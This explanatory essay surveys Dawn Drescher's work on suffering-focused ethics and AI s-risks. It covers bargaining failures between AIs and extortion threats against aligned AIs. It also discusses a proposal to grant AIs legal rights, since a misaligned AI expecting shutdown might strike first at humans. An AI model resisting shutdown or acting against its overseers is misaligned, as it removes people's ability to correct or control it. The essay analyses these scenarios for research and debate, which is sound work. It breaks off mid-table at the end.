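# Dawn Drescher's writing on suffering-focused ethics and s-risks from AI

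## Who Dawn Drescher is and how much weight she gives to suffering

Dawn Drescher is a software engineer who writes about how to do the most good with limited money and time. She belongs to the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members try to answer that question with evidence and argument, and she publishes mostly on her blog, Impartial Priorities, and on the discussion sites EA Forum and LessWrong. Drescher has an MSc in computer science, founded the group EA Berlin, and worked for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which researches how advanced AI could lead to suffering on an enormous scale. She also ran two charities that raised money through events, music and art for animal rights and international development groups. Around 2020 she moved from general research on priorities towards risks from AI, and she later launched a crowdsourced charity evaluator. She has donated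 to research on invertebrates. Some of her older posts appear under the name Telofy.

Drescher writes about both soil worms and superintelligent machines. She connects these subjects through the view that severe suffering is so bad that happiness can hardly ever make up for it. She has put that view in checkable form twice, as a number in 2023 and as a set of quiz answers in 2026, and the two do not quite match.

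### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

Two texts from the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), now called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), define the terms Drescher works with. In *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), Lukas Gloor uses "suffering-focused ethics" as an umbrella term for moral views that give first or special priority to preventing suffering. Most people who hold such a view think other things matter too.

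Gloor bases the case on four intuitions, and a reader can accept one without the rest. One is that making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people. Gloor imagines two planets. On the first, 1,000 beings live in misery and a visitor could help them. The second is empty, and the visitor could create a million happy beings there. Many people would help the miserable beings first, although going to the empty planet would produce a thousand times as many happy lives.

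The philosopher Christoph Fehige turned this intuition into a theory called antifrustrationism. In his view, a frustrated preference is bad, but creating a being whose preferences are all satisfied adds no value, since nobody would have missed anything if that being had never existed. We therefore have a duty, on his theory, to satisfy the preferences of beings who exist, but no duty to create more satisfied beings.

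A separate intuition concerns the intensity of suffering. Gloor offers a choice between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect experience machine. Anyone who chooses death seems to judge that, for them, even a much larger amount of happiness cannot make up for torture. Gloor's other two intuitions are that happiness may just be the absence of suffering, an idea with Buddhist and Epicurean roots, and that values other than relief from suffering have diminishing returns.

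An s-risk is a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far more than Earth has seen so far. That definition comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), a talk at an EA conference in Boston. The speaker sorted risks by scope (how many beings they affect) and severity (how bad the outcome is for each one). A fatal car crash is severe but narrow in scope. Human extinction affects all future generations and removes everything valuable. An s-risk would be worse in both scope and severity, because it could reach sentient life across the universe and would add much that everyone wants to avoid.

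Nobody has to intend such an outcome. The speaker's examples include artificial minds that suffer without any means of telling us, an AI that runs sentient simulations for an unrelated purpose, and conflicts in which agents cause suffering to get their way. The speaker also warned that even if s-risks are the worst risks, preventing them is not necessarily the best thing to do, because that also depends on how probable they are, how likely efforts are to reduce them, and how many people are already trying. Extreme values can greatly affect the answer, though values alone cannot settle it.

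### One second against ten years

Drescher's values are extreme by most people's standards. In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*, Drescher (2023) ranked work on s-risks above work on AI alignment. She wrote in the same post that she would accept one second of extreme suffering in her own life in exchange for ten years of extreme bliss. Ten years is about 315 million seconds, which she rounded to a ratio of "1 to 300 million".

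At that rate, eighty years of unbroken bliss would make up for eight seconds of suffering. Gloor's trade is a week of torture for forty years of bliss. A week is 604,800 seconds, so Drescher would want roughly six million years. For any trade that fits inside a human life, then, her position is close to the view that nothing can outweigh torture. But because her ratio is finite, enough bliss would outweigh even torture, which could matter to someone reasoning about cosmic populations.

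She warns that the ratio is "highly unstable" when she varies the scenario, and she claims only that she disvalues suffering many orders of magnitude more than she values bliss. She gives this warning only briefly, but it is important because a single ratio may not describe someone's preferences. A second of agony is over almost before a person can take it in, so somebody might accept it for ten years of bliss but refuse an hour of agony for 36,000 years of bliss, which is the same ratio, or refuse the hour however much bliss was offered.

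Drescher's ratio may also not carry over from trades within one life to trades between many. In another of Gloor's thought experiments, a person on a beach walks barefoot over hot sand to go for a swim and finds the pain worth it. If a supercomputer instead ran painful hot-sand moments on a tenth of its capacity and happy swimming moments on the rest, with no memory or anticipation linking them, it would be much less clear that the pain was worth it, because whoever feels the sand never gets the swim. If Gloor is right, a ratio that Drescher found by imagining her own trade probably gives suffering too little weight when other beings do the suffering. A critic could also argue that if personal trades do not carry over to other people, the figure of 300 million gives no guidance on the impartial case, in either direction.

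### The quiz of 2026

The ratio doesn't show what Drescher thinks about creating new beings, happy or not. She addressed that question in April 2026, in a three-question quiz that opened her five-part series on welfare biology (the study of how well wild animals fare). The quiz was meant to help readers find out which of her later conclusions followed from their own premises.

The first question compares a world of 10 billion beings with deeply fulfilling lives to a world of 100 trillion whose lives are barely worth living. The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that the second world is better because it contains more total welfare. A reader can (a) accept the claim, (b) strongly prefer the smaller and happier world, or (c) set the comparison aside and hold only that a mind must have protection once it exists.

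Next, Drescher asks whether preventing a life full of suffering and creating a life full of joy are morally symmetric. The options are (a) yes; (b) no, prevention matters more, and creating joyful lives is nice but not obligatory; and (c) no, creating joyful lives is important too, but somewhat less so.

Someone who picks (a) both times is a symmetric total utilitarian, for whom the value of more small animals depends on whether a typical one has a good life. If it does, the more animals the better, a stance Drescher compares to Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favours very large families. Answering (b) both times amounts to something like antifrustrationism. Someone with that view wants to prevent lives that may well go badly, even at 50/50 odds, and has no strong obligation to create good ones. Drescher likens this to the pro-choice position on abortion. Answering (c) to the first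 question and something in between on the second leads to a middle position, which she compares to being pro-life. Someone who holds it would not kill existing beings or feel bound to create more, but would try to improve the lives already under way.

The third question is which invertebrates can suffer. A soil nematode, a tiny roundworm, has about 302 neurons; a mite has roughly 2,750, a springtail 6,000 and an ant 250,000. Readers can (a) treat all four as probably sentient, (b) assign probabilities of about 7% for nematodes, 30% for mites and springtails and 50% or more for ants, (c) leave out nematodes, or (d) leave out every invertebrate. The 7% figure comes from the research group Rethink Priorities.

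Drescher's own answers are all (b). The third has large consequences because of the headcounts she gives: about 4.89 × 10²⁰ soil nematodes and about 10¹⁹ soil arthropods, which include mites, springtails and ants. Multiplying the first number by 6.8% and the second by 30% still gives an expected number of sentient nematodes about eleven times that of sentient arthropods.

A headcount doesn't measure how much each animal can suffer, and Drescher's view on that has shifted. She used to assume that most animals with even fairly few neurons have a roughly human capacity for welfare. She did not think this likely, but she could not tell whether it was too high or too low. When Rethink Priorities published estimates for different species, she found it odd that humans ranked so high, but said she would probably adopt the results anyway. Later in the 2026 series, she gives her own model of what invertebrate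 pain is like.

"Antifrustrationist" only loosely fits her second answer. In Fehige's theory a new, satisfied life has no value, whereas answer (b) describes such a life as nice, which presumably means it is worth something. The quiz also has no answer for people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion because they care about quality but see nothing asymmetric about creating happy people. Drescher says only that she feels closest to antifrustrationism. The 2023 ratio of 300 million to one may explain why she goes no further, since a strict antifrustrationist would not let the bliss of newly created beings offset suffering at any ratio. Her two statements are compatible if happiness counts for a little within an existing life and for next to nothing as a reason to start a new one, though she has not spelled this out.

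She therefore wants fewer small, short-lived invertebrates to be born, as long as the method used to reduce births does not cause more suffering.

### Why she does not want to destroy the world

In 2023, in her own replies under the EA Forum copy of *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*, Drescher addressed a worry about what she calls "naive negative utilitarians", who care only about reducing suffering and might conclude that they should end the world. Some people think that, because of this danger, anyone who considers s-risks important should say so only in private. Drescher finds the worry greatly exaggerated. She points out that utilitarians who value happiness could just as well decide to kill everyone and replace them with beings that have a greater capacity for it, and nobody stops talking about happiness because of that. She also denies that one has to be a negative utilitarian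 to care about s-risks, since people can want less suffering alongside many other things.

Her main reply is that there is a "huge chasm between axiology and morality". Axiology is about which states of the world are better or worse, and morality is about what to do. Drescher has strong intuitions about axiology, but she thinks their implications for morality are an unsolved research question that would occupy whole think tanks for decades. So a person may value empty space over today's Earth and still not want to kill anybody.

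Elsewhere she describes her practical ethics as a pyramid. Her axiology is at the top and includes the amount of suffering and frustrated preferences across the history of the world. The next level is an ethical theory that gives a direction, such as reducing suffering. The bottom level consists of principles and heuristics for daily use. These have to win cooperation, or at least not provoke overwhelming opposition. They also have to work with poor information, keep a person within the law, and be possible to live by for a lifetime. Drescher expects them to be messy because they come out of negotiation with everyone else who has preferences. She includes evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that agents who never meet can still cooperate because each can treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose.

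Destroying the world would be a bad plan because it would wreck cooperation with nearly everyone, and Drescher says the suffering-focused people she knows care deeply about being cooperative. It might not even work, since she expects expanding alien civilisations to fill the empty space eventually.

This blocks the step only in practice. The point about aliens is a guess about the universe, and the appeal to cooperation depends on there being other agents whose goodwill or similar reasoning matters. If emptiness were guaranteed to be permanent and nobody were left to bargain with, nothing in the axiology itself would count against it. Drescher would probably answer that we never face such a situation. That is a fair answer, and other consequentialists need one like it, because most theories that rank outcomes imply that we should do something monstrous in a sufficiently contrived case.

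### People who would rather go on living

Drescher says many people share the intuition that suffering is more bad than bliss is good. One commenter on her 2023 post assumed that virtually everyone would rather die than face unlimited suffering. Another replied that people differ quite a lot on this. Drescher's exchanges on LessWrong include some striking examples of these differences.

Charlie Steiner thought s-risks were only a bit worse than death. Drescher asked whether Steiner would really never give up three hours of life to avoid one hour of the worst pain Steiner had ever felt. Steiner answered that this was basically never worth doing, because three hours of life were enough incentive to endure an hour of agony, though one hour of life would not be. Another commenter considered one person's death worse than trillions of people suffering the most extreme agony, even for trillions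 of years. Drescher thought this preference was very rare and said she would hate to have it applied to her. She also recalled someone who was willing to cook in a lava lake forever if that meant continuing to exist, but when pressed she admitted that she had extrapolated "forever" from a comment almost three years old.

A commenter, tslarm, asked whether such a person would still prefer existence once they were in the lava. Drescher believed this person expected to. She replied that whether people really want what they say they want is none of her business, and that what it implies for beings nobody can ask is a largely empirical question without an answer yet. She described herself as an "intersubjective moral antirealist", meaning roughly that she sees morality as something agents work out between them, with no moral facts behind it. These forum comments show that thoughtful people can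 differ from her by many orders of magnitude, but there are too few of them to tell how common either preference is.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had raised a harder problem in an earlier LessWrong debate about s-risks, which is that creatures often prefer to keep living even when extreme pain is possible. Suffering-focused utilitarians tend to discount this preference because evolution would have produced a will to live whether or not the life was worth it. But Christiano argued that evolution also produced our horror of intense suffering, so that horror is no better a guide to moral facts than the wish to survive.

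This objection is weaker against Drescher than against a moral realist, because she does not claim that her intuitions track moral facts. But her position has a different drawback. If morality is a compromise between agents, her figure of 300 million is only one proposal among many, including Steiner's.

Christiano also objected to the way people use very large ratios when they are unsure of their values. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that suffering outweighs bliss 300 million to one and that the two weigh the same. If the badness of a second of suffering is set at 1, a second of bliss is worth either 1 or almost nothing, which averages to about a half and gives a ratio of 2 to 1. If the value of a second of bliss is set at 1 instead, the badness of a second of suffering averages about 150 million, for a ratio of 150 million to 1. The result depends almost entirely on which quantity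 is held fixed, and there is no agreed way to choose. This is a difficulty for Drescher, who reports that her own ratio varies widely from one scenario to the next, and she does not address it in her post.

### Does suffering dominate in nature?

Drescher's hope for fewer invertebrates also rests on an empirical judgment, since she describes the ones she would prevent as "likely-suffering". When introducing the field, she cited the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who argued in 1995 that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature because most species produce many offspring, most of which die young.

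Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, found an error in Ng's original model. The corrected model no longer shows that suffering predominates and leaves open whether suffering or enjoyment does. A higher rate of failure to reproduce can make average welfare worse or better, depending on the species.

A made-up example shows the surprising half of that result. Suppose nine of every ten offspring fail. If failure feels as bad as success feels good, suffering outweighs enjoyment nine to one. But intense pain may take a lot of the body's resources to produce, and it brings little benefit to an animal that will almost certainly fail anyway, so natural selection may favour weaker pain. If each failure feels only a tenth as bad as success feels good, enjoyment slightly outweighs suffering, 1 to 0.9.

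Groff (2019), in *How much do wild animals suffer*, cautioned that the new paper does not show that enjoyment predominates. Groff also noted that much of the writing on wild animals cites several sources for the view that suffering predominates, but that these all lead back to Ng's 1995 paper.

A commenter on the quiz told Drescher about the correction, added that most people who work on wild animal welfare now think they know too little to judge, and asked whether she had particular reasons for the net-negative view. Drescher answered that she had skimmed the paper long ago and had not made the connection. She then drafted a passage for her article with two criticisms of the model. The first is that weaker pain would save hardly any energy in an animal with only a few hundred neurons, and evolution could save energy in simpler ways, such as lethargy or fewer offspring. The second is that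 the model leaves out agency. She argued that intense pain or stress helps a fly immediately by triggering an escape, so selection would preserve it however many flies die young.

In her draft, Drescher credits Groff and Ng with anticipating both problems. They concede that nobody knows the biological cost of suffering, and they call for empirical models to supplement the equation.

The two criticisms have opposite implications for the animals she worries about most, and Drescher did not reconcile them. She remarked in the same reply that pain is much more likely to be wasted on nematodes because they can do little about a harmful stimulus, which is a reason to expect less suffering in by far the largest group. But if weaker pain barely benefits a nematode, selection will do little to remove the pain.

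She ended with an analogy to an acquaintance's father, who had some 15 to 20 children. The ones the acquaintance knows about struggle with addiction and are in and out of prison. Even if their lives were net positive in aggregate, she wrote, that would not be enough for her to advocate having children in this way. So the correction matters most to readers who answered (a) in her quiz, because their answer depends entirely on whether the total is positive or negative. Drescher would prevent the births at even odds, which is roughly where Groff and Ng leave the question.

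## The 2023 argument for working on AI s-risks before alignment

In May 2023 Drescher applied these values to AI in a LessWrong post, *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*. She called work against s-risks from AI the top priority of our time and asked why so few people in effective altruism and AI safety agreed. She ranked this work above alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals or values its makers intend. She described the post as "quick-and-dirty", and nearly all of the argument is in its footnotes.

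Drescher compared work on s-risks from AI with work on alignment, using a scheme common in effective altruism that rates a problem by its importance, its neglectedness (how few people work on it) and its tractability (how much further work would achieve). She thought s-risks rated higher on all three. She was writing for people who had given up hope of influencing how AI turns out. She thanked those who already had a particular idea for solving alignment, and exempted them from her argument.

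### Tools that any AI would want

An aligned AI has goals that at least roughly resemble human values. Most possible goals don't, so Drescher argued that alignment makes enemies of most possible agents. Humans' one advantage over these agents is a head start of a decade or two. She did not want to play an adversarial game against most superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than humans at nearly everything), though she wondered whether her reluctance came only from her agreeable temperament.

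A working alignment method would also leave unsolved what Drescher calls the deployment problem. If AIs that resist alignment already exist, someone has to impose the method on them. One proposal is a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. She considers such solutions morally ambiguous and highly intractable.

Drescher thinks averting s-risks mostly means preventing destructive conflict between AIs. A method for avoiding such conflict would be useful to an AI whatever its goals, so any reasonably rational AI would adopt it to gain from trade. Researchers could put their solutions into public training data, where future AIs would find them, and could add Schelling points, which are obvious options that parties can settle on without talking to each other.

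A commenter asked whether Drescher hoped for an argument for human value that every AI would accept. She answered that she only wanted a value-neutral instrument such as escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until both sides have delivered. Escrow often lets two people who don't trust each other trade when they might otherwise fight until one of them is dead.

She also compares the two problems to shooting at a range, where it's much easier to avoid killing the people next to you than to hit the centre of the target. Alignment has to hit a tiny part of the space of possible values, whereas s-risk work only has to avoid some outliers.

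The comparison works for accidents, but many of the s-risks Drescher has in mind involve threats, where someone deliberately targets the bystanders. She also wrote that a single AI with perhaps 1% of the others' power could ruin coordination for all of them. If so, it is not enough for most AIs to adopt a good method. Escrow has a similar weakness, since it needs a third party whom both sides trust and neither can rob, and Drescher does not say who would fill that role among superintelligences.

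### The probabilities

Her estimate of the risk begins with a multipolar takeoff, a rise of advanced AI in which several systems or developers hold comparable power. She put its probability at maybe 90%. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been slow, so she expected a takeoff lasting months or years, which would give competitors time to keep up. She then guessed that an s-risk was 1–10% as likely as a multipolar takeoff.

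Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.9–9%. Drescher's stated range, for the time until shortly after the first superintelligence, is 0.1–10%. The upper ends nearly match, but her lower end is a ninth of the product's. If a multipolar takeoff has a 90% chance, a total of 0.1% means that about one such takeoff in 900 ends in an s-risk. In the comments, she used one in ten for this share and called it a "wild guess".

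By late 2026, Drescher's 90% estimate looked reasonable because several leading developers were in a close race. However, released models don't show what companies keep internal, and one developer could still gain a large lead once AI does most of the research. But if an AI with 1% of the leader's power counts, as Drescher suggests, she would be wrong only if that lead were enormous.

The race provides much less evidence about her second number. She argues that one coordination failure can start a war between AIs, but a war is not in itself an s-risk, and she doesn't estimate how often one would lead to astronomical suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes the worst s-risks as much less likely than human extinction.

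### A factor of a trillion

Drescher was not much troubled by low probabilities. In the comments on the EA Forum copy of the post, she wrote that, leaving probabilities aside, s-risk work beats other work on existential risks by a factor of 10¹² for her. If s-risks are ten times less likely, the factor is still 10¹¹.

She does not show how she arrived at this figure, but most of it can be reconstructed. Her ratio of suffering to bliss accounts for a factor of about 3 × 10⁸. She estimated that a tenth as many people work on s-risks as on alignment, naming the Center on Long-Term Risk, to some extent the Center for Reducing Suffering, and perhaps a few groups that address the subject incidentally. If an extra person achieves ten times as much in a field with a tenth of the people, neglectedness accounts for another factor of 10. Multiplying the two gives about 3 × 10⁹, which leaves a factor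 of a little over 300 unexplained. This is presumably tractability, though some of it could also be neglectedness, because "other" existential-risk work covers more people than alignment does.

Anyone who weighs a second of suffering and a second of bliss equally has to drop the factor of 3 × 10⁸. That leaves s-risk work ahead by a factor of about 3,000, or 300 after accounting for s-risks being ten times less likely. This fits Drescher's remark that the work may interest even utilitarians who lean somewhat towards happiness. With equal weights, however, the case depends on the unexplained factor of 300 for tractability. Without it, the tenfold advantage in neglectedness and the tenfold disadvantage in probability cancel out, and s-risk work and alignment work come out equal.

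Drescher's argument depends mostly on this ratio, even though the ratio is unstable. The argument also assumes that an s-risk would contain about as many seconds of extreme suffering as a good future would of extreme bliss. If the good future were a million times larger, her ratio of a trillion would shrink to a million. The exact exponent therefore means little, though a ratio of a million would still favour working on s-risks first.

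### Why others work on something else

Drescher wrote the post as a question and suggested several answers. Some people think s-risks are too unlikely, and she refers them to her estimate. Others accept that s-risks are a tenth as likely as extinction and so give them lower priority, but she thinks this ignores how much worse s-risks would be. A third group may find it hard to work on anything other than the most probable future, and she has no response to this.

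The subject may also be too unpleasant. Drescher replies that the daily work consists of game theory simulations and papers, which are dry enough to keep the suffering out of mind. This will not help everybody. One LessWrong commenter with trauma related to pain wrote that thinking about s-risks for long was frightening and made it hard to think clearly. Perhaps the rich tech founders who pay for research would also rather hear about moonshots. Drescher suggests telling them that the work unlocks trades that benefit all our descendants, then explaining it fully so that nobody is misled. She says this framing would, if anything, reduce her own motivation.

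Drescher suggests that s-risks may be unpopular in people's circles of friends, and offers no rebuttal. She thinks it quite likely that too few people know about s-risks, and lists things to read. She also accepts that some people have tried the work and found no role that suits them. She was in that position herself because direct research gave her feedback too slowly to hold her attention, so she turned to improving how such projects get funded.

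The last worry is that discussing s-risks will encourage negative utilitarians who want to destroy the world. Besides the replies described earlier, Drescher compares avoiding the topic for this reason to banning public discussion of gun violence in case it helps people who want to overthrow the US constitution. Another answer in the thread is that extinction would kill people alive today, while the worst s-risks would probably affect digital minds that don't exist yet. This may explain more than the fear of negative utilitarians does, since it requires only ordinary concern for oneself and one's contemporaries.

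### Choosing a way to choose

A more serious objection, from a commenter on the EA Forum, was that if some game-theoretic solution lets all intelligent agents avoid conflict, the AIs should find it themselves, because it would let them gain from trade. If only some kinds of AI would avoid conflict, the commenter argued, the task is to build those kinds. Another commenter, who also considered AI conflict a top priority, agreed and would not have used Drescher's argument to support that priority.

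Drescher answered that there are several incompatible ways to trade for mutual benefit. Before two agents can agree on a deal, they must agree on a method for choosing one, and each may do better under a different method. Game theorists call such a method a bargaining solution, a rule that picks one division of the gains when many are possible.

Suppose AIs A and B must divide 100 units of computing power and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A gains one point from every unit. B gains three points per unit but has no use for more than 50 units. Three well-known rules give three different answers:

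| Bargaining solution | Rule | Units for A | Units for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximise the product of the two gains | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Give each the same fraction of the most it could get | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Kalai (equal gains) | Give both the same number of points | 75 | 25 |

A prefers Kalai's rule and B prefers Nash's. If each commits to its favourite, their demands add up to 125 of the 100 available units and both end up with nothing. They can also disagree about how to scale the points, because Kalai's rule needs a common scale for the two AIs' gains, while the other two rules give the same answer under any scaling. More intelligence does not obviously remove this problem, since each side may understand all three rules perfectly and still insist on the one that gives it the most.

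Drescher also pointed to wars and failed negotiations in which clever people mistook an honest threat for a bluff or lost control of their own bluff. She argued that even a superintelligence will be unsure whether another is lying or hiding something.

This uncertainty would shrink if AIs could inspect each other's code or commitments, as the agents studied in open-source game theory can. Such an agent can commit to cooperating if and only if the other has made the same commitment, so neither has to rely on a promise. But the ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may do this before either sees the other's commitment.

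### Safe Pareto improvements in 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk now puts much of its effort into safe Pareto improvements, which don't require agents to agree on what counts as fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents bargain as hard as before but arrange for a failure to do less harm. For example, they could agree to simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting a real one.

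Surrogate goals are another example. An AI gives its successor a new goal and makes it care about that goal slightly more than about the original one. Imagine an AI that cares about human welfare and builds a successor that also hates the sight of a certain harmless pattern. An extortionist's best threat is then to display the pattern on a trillion screens rather than to torture people. The successor gives in to this threat as often as it would have given in to the threat of torture, so the extortionist loses nothing by switching. But if the extortionist carries out the threat, nobody gets hurt.

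AIs may still decline such arrangements. An AI might fear that the other side will demand more once failure is less harmful, just as insured people may take more risks. Two AIs may also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which recreates the original bargaining problem at a higher level. DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions in 2024 under which agents would all choose the same one, but their result requires agents to verify how another's commitment would have responded to commitments it never faced. This takes much more knowledge of the other agent than checking what it will actually do.

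In reply to the EA Forum objection, DiGiovanni concedes that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help, but he writes that early AIs or their developers could rule them out by mistake. Alignment work itself could lead to such a mistake. As a precaution, developers might forbid an AI from ever changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Letting the AI adopt surrogate goals when it can't reach any human would solve this at little risk.

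DiGiovanni's argument is better than Drescher's, though more modest. She hoped to supply AIs with solutions they would gladly adopt. On his account, the work helps only when AIs would otherwise have lost an option that they would normally have found and used. His agenda also mentions her idea of putting good material on the subject in training data. Drescher had become less sure of that idea. When an EA Forum commenter warned that publishing game theory simulations could be dangerous, she agreed and wondered whether it would help if one AI had read the research while many others had not.

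The work is still at an early stage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, the group held a workshop in February, published DiGiovanni's agenda in April, and later reported its first tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. It blamed "very limited capacity" for slow progress and started a four-week course to find more researchers. Of its eight summer fellows, one worked on safe Pareto improvements and six on the personas of language models. By November, the group's list of research included plans for 2027 and a post on three obstacles that could stop an agent from agreeing to safe Pareto improvements.

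Drescher's point about neglect therefore still holds. In *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, Cook (2025) asked donors for just $400,000 to complete the organisation's target budget for 2026. But the field's small size does not show that an extra researcher would achieve ten times as much, particularly while basic questions about AIs' incentives remain open.

### When an AI is nearly aligned

Drescher's estimate of the risk drew another objection on the EA Forum. A commenter argued that threatening to simulate torture would not work on an AI that cares only about making paperclips, and asked why AIs would make such threats if alignment is as hopeless as she says. The commenter suggested that she must expect AIs that are almost but not completely aligned. "Exactly!" Drescher replied, adding that even GPT-4 sounded "pretty aligned", maybe dangerously so. She thought that merely appearing to have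 human-like values could invite trouble from less aligned agents.

Her reply keeps the threat scenario plausible, but it also implies that work on alignment can contribute to s-risks. Partial success at alignment could be worse than complete failure, and even complete success would not end the danger, because adversaries could threaten the people an aligned AI cares about. Surrogate goals are meant for this case, so they would be most valuable to an AI whose makers had largely solved alignment.

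Lukas Gloor had considered the same trade-off before Drescher wrote her post, and viewed alignment more favorably than she did. He argued that an AI indifferent to suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals, for instance as components of its software or in detailed simulations of evolution. A compassionate AI would accept some inefficiency to avoid this. But alignment work also makes near misses more likely, and a few of those could be exceptionally bad. For example, a botched attempt to create as many happy minds as possible might create vast numbers of minds in conditions that make some of them miserable.

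Overall, Gloor judged alignment to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for suffering-focused aims when researchers pay little attention to such failures, and strongly positive when they take care to avoid them. He favoured systems that let humans notice and correct flaws, and warned against trying to write complete human values into early AIs. He later wrote that the effect of additional alignment work on s-risks is hard to determine, partly because AI companies would try to align their systems anyway. He expected targeted measures against s-risks to matter more, and thought alignment researchers were best placed to develop many of them, because this requires understanding how advanced AIs work inside.

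This view differs from Drescher's in two ways. First, she wanted newcomers from outside both fields to take up s-risks, while Gloor wanted help from people already in alignment. Second, if much of the suffering would come from AIs that are merely indifferent, then averting s-risks is not mostly a matter of preventing conflict. Two AIs could trade peacefully while both ran suffering minds as software. Drescher's tools would do nothing about that unless one of the AIs cared about the suffering. She later emphasized getting chosen values into AI systems more.

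### From escrow to legal rights

Two years after the LessWrong post, Drescher's *Beyond Control* (2025) applied the idea of trade to relations between humans and AIs. The essay is based on *AI Rights for Human Safety* by the legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026), which she read before its law review publication. They describe humans and a misaligned AI as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Humans want to shut down an AI that uses resources for unwanted ends, and the AI, expecting this, wants to strike first. Each side does best to disable the other whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace.

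Drescher writes that punishment does not help because an AI that already expects deletion has no reason to fear a fine. A right not to be switched off would be fragile, since humans would only lose by honouring it and the AI would doubt that they would. The proposal is instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI could then trade a cancer cure for computing power. As long as both sides expect many such trades, each has more to gain from peace than from a single attack, and an AI with property has something to lose if it breaks the law.

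The essay extends her case for trade over conflict, with contract law serving the purpose that escrow served in the 2023 post. It adds a mechanism that the earlier post lacked, in which repeated dealings and property give an AI a reason to keep its word. It also adds a moral argument from preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy the preferences of all beings who have them. On that view, it is arbitrary to favour human goals over those of a sophisticated AI. But the essay is about human safety and does not mention s-risks.

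The arrangement also depends on a balance of power. Drescher considers the objection that we do not give thieves a right to property just because they managed to steal it. Her more cynical reply is that governments are far stronger than thieves, and that we should bargain with thieves if they were comparably strong. One LessWrong commenter expected AIs to outgrow humanity until they could easily ignore it and the gains from trading with humans no longer restrained them. The arrangement might keep the peace during the transition and then fail when AIs become most powerful.

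Beings who never had any bargaining power would get even less from it. Drescher told a reader on the EA Forum that she worried particularly about AIs creating minds that can suffer, such as emulations of animal brains. Such minds could hardly sign contracts or bring lawsuits, and two AIs might profit from trading them.

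## Superintelligence, simulated suffering and cooperation between AIs

In May 2026, in the last of her five posts on welfare biology, Drescher returned to minds with no bargaining power. She asked how much suffering a superintelligence might add to or remove from the world, and concluded that this depends almost entirely on the AI's values. She then made a calculation about simulated animals and argued that AIs in distant parts of the universe might have reason to avoid such simulations.

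### Replaying evolution

A Dyson swarm is a vast number of solar collectors orbiting a star. Drescher expects a superintelligence to build one because the sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, while waste heat limits how much power anyone can use on Earth. Following a 2013 design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, she estimates that machines could take Mercury apart for material in 31 years. The finished swarm would block nearly all of Earth's sunlight unless its builder left a gap. The gap would reduce the collecting area by about 0.004%, but an indifferent AI might not accept even that loss.

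The AI could use some of this power to simulate evolution. Drescher's main reason is that a superintelligence has to consider other superintelligences, which it may trade with or fight. Some may be too far away ever to contact, but it could still cooperate with them through evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). To predict what they value, it could simulate the evolution of intelligent species many times and see which values emerge.

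Drescher works out the cost of simulating the last 500 million years of animal life neuron by neuron. She puts the number of neurons that have ever existed at just under 10³⁷. The average animal lives for only about 10⁴ seconds, or just under three hours, because most nematodes and arthropods die young. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 10⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic):

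10³⁷ neurons × 10⁴ seconds × 10⁷ FLOP per neuron-second = 10⁴⁸ FLOP

Drescher gives the swarm's speed as 10⁴² FLOP per second. At that speed, one run should take 10⁶ seconds, or 12 days, but she says three weeks. The difference probably comes from her cross-check, in which she multiplies 10²⁵ neurons alive at any moment by the 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds in 500 million years and rounds the result to 10⁴¹ neuron-seconds. Without the rounding, a run takes 18.5 days and a million runs take 51,000 years, close to her figures of three weeks and 50,000 years.

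The AI would need many runs because evolution depends heavily on chance. But the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. A hundred runs would take about five years and cut the error to a tenth of a single run's, while a million would cut it to a thousandth. An AI that needed only a rough estimate would stop after fewer runs.

A million runs of 500 million years each would contain as much animal life as 500 trillion years of Earth's present biosphere. In the first post, Drescher had estimated that a million replays of 3 million years would take about three years and exceed 30 billion years of Earth's biosphere. By the last post's method, they would take about 300 years and equal 3 trillion years of biosphere. Both earlier figures are a hundred times too low and would fit ten thousand replays.

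Drescher's figure for the swarm's speed, 10⁴² FLOP per second, also looks optimistic. Under Landauer's principle, the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Drescher assumes computers that use a million times this minimum. If one FLOP counts as one bit, which is generous, the sun's whole output would power 1.3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP per second, about an eighth of her figure. She writes that only about 10²⁶ watts would be left as useful work, which lowers the rate to 3.5 × 10⁴⁰. Colder computers need less energy, but even with the sun's full output they would have to run at about 40 kelvin to reach 10⁴². Radiators that cold would have to cover a sphere about a hundred times as wide as Earth's orbit.

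Neurons may also take more computation to simulate than she assumes. *What it's like to be a worm* describes OpenWorm, which after 15 years has still not finished emulating a nematode's 302 neurons. The worm's nervous system may look simple only because people ignore complex processes inside its cells. Drescher estimates that simulating molecules would take about a billion times as much computation.

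| Assumptions | One run | A million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Drescher's rounded inputs | 12 days | 32,000 years |
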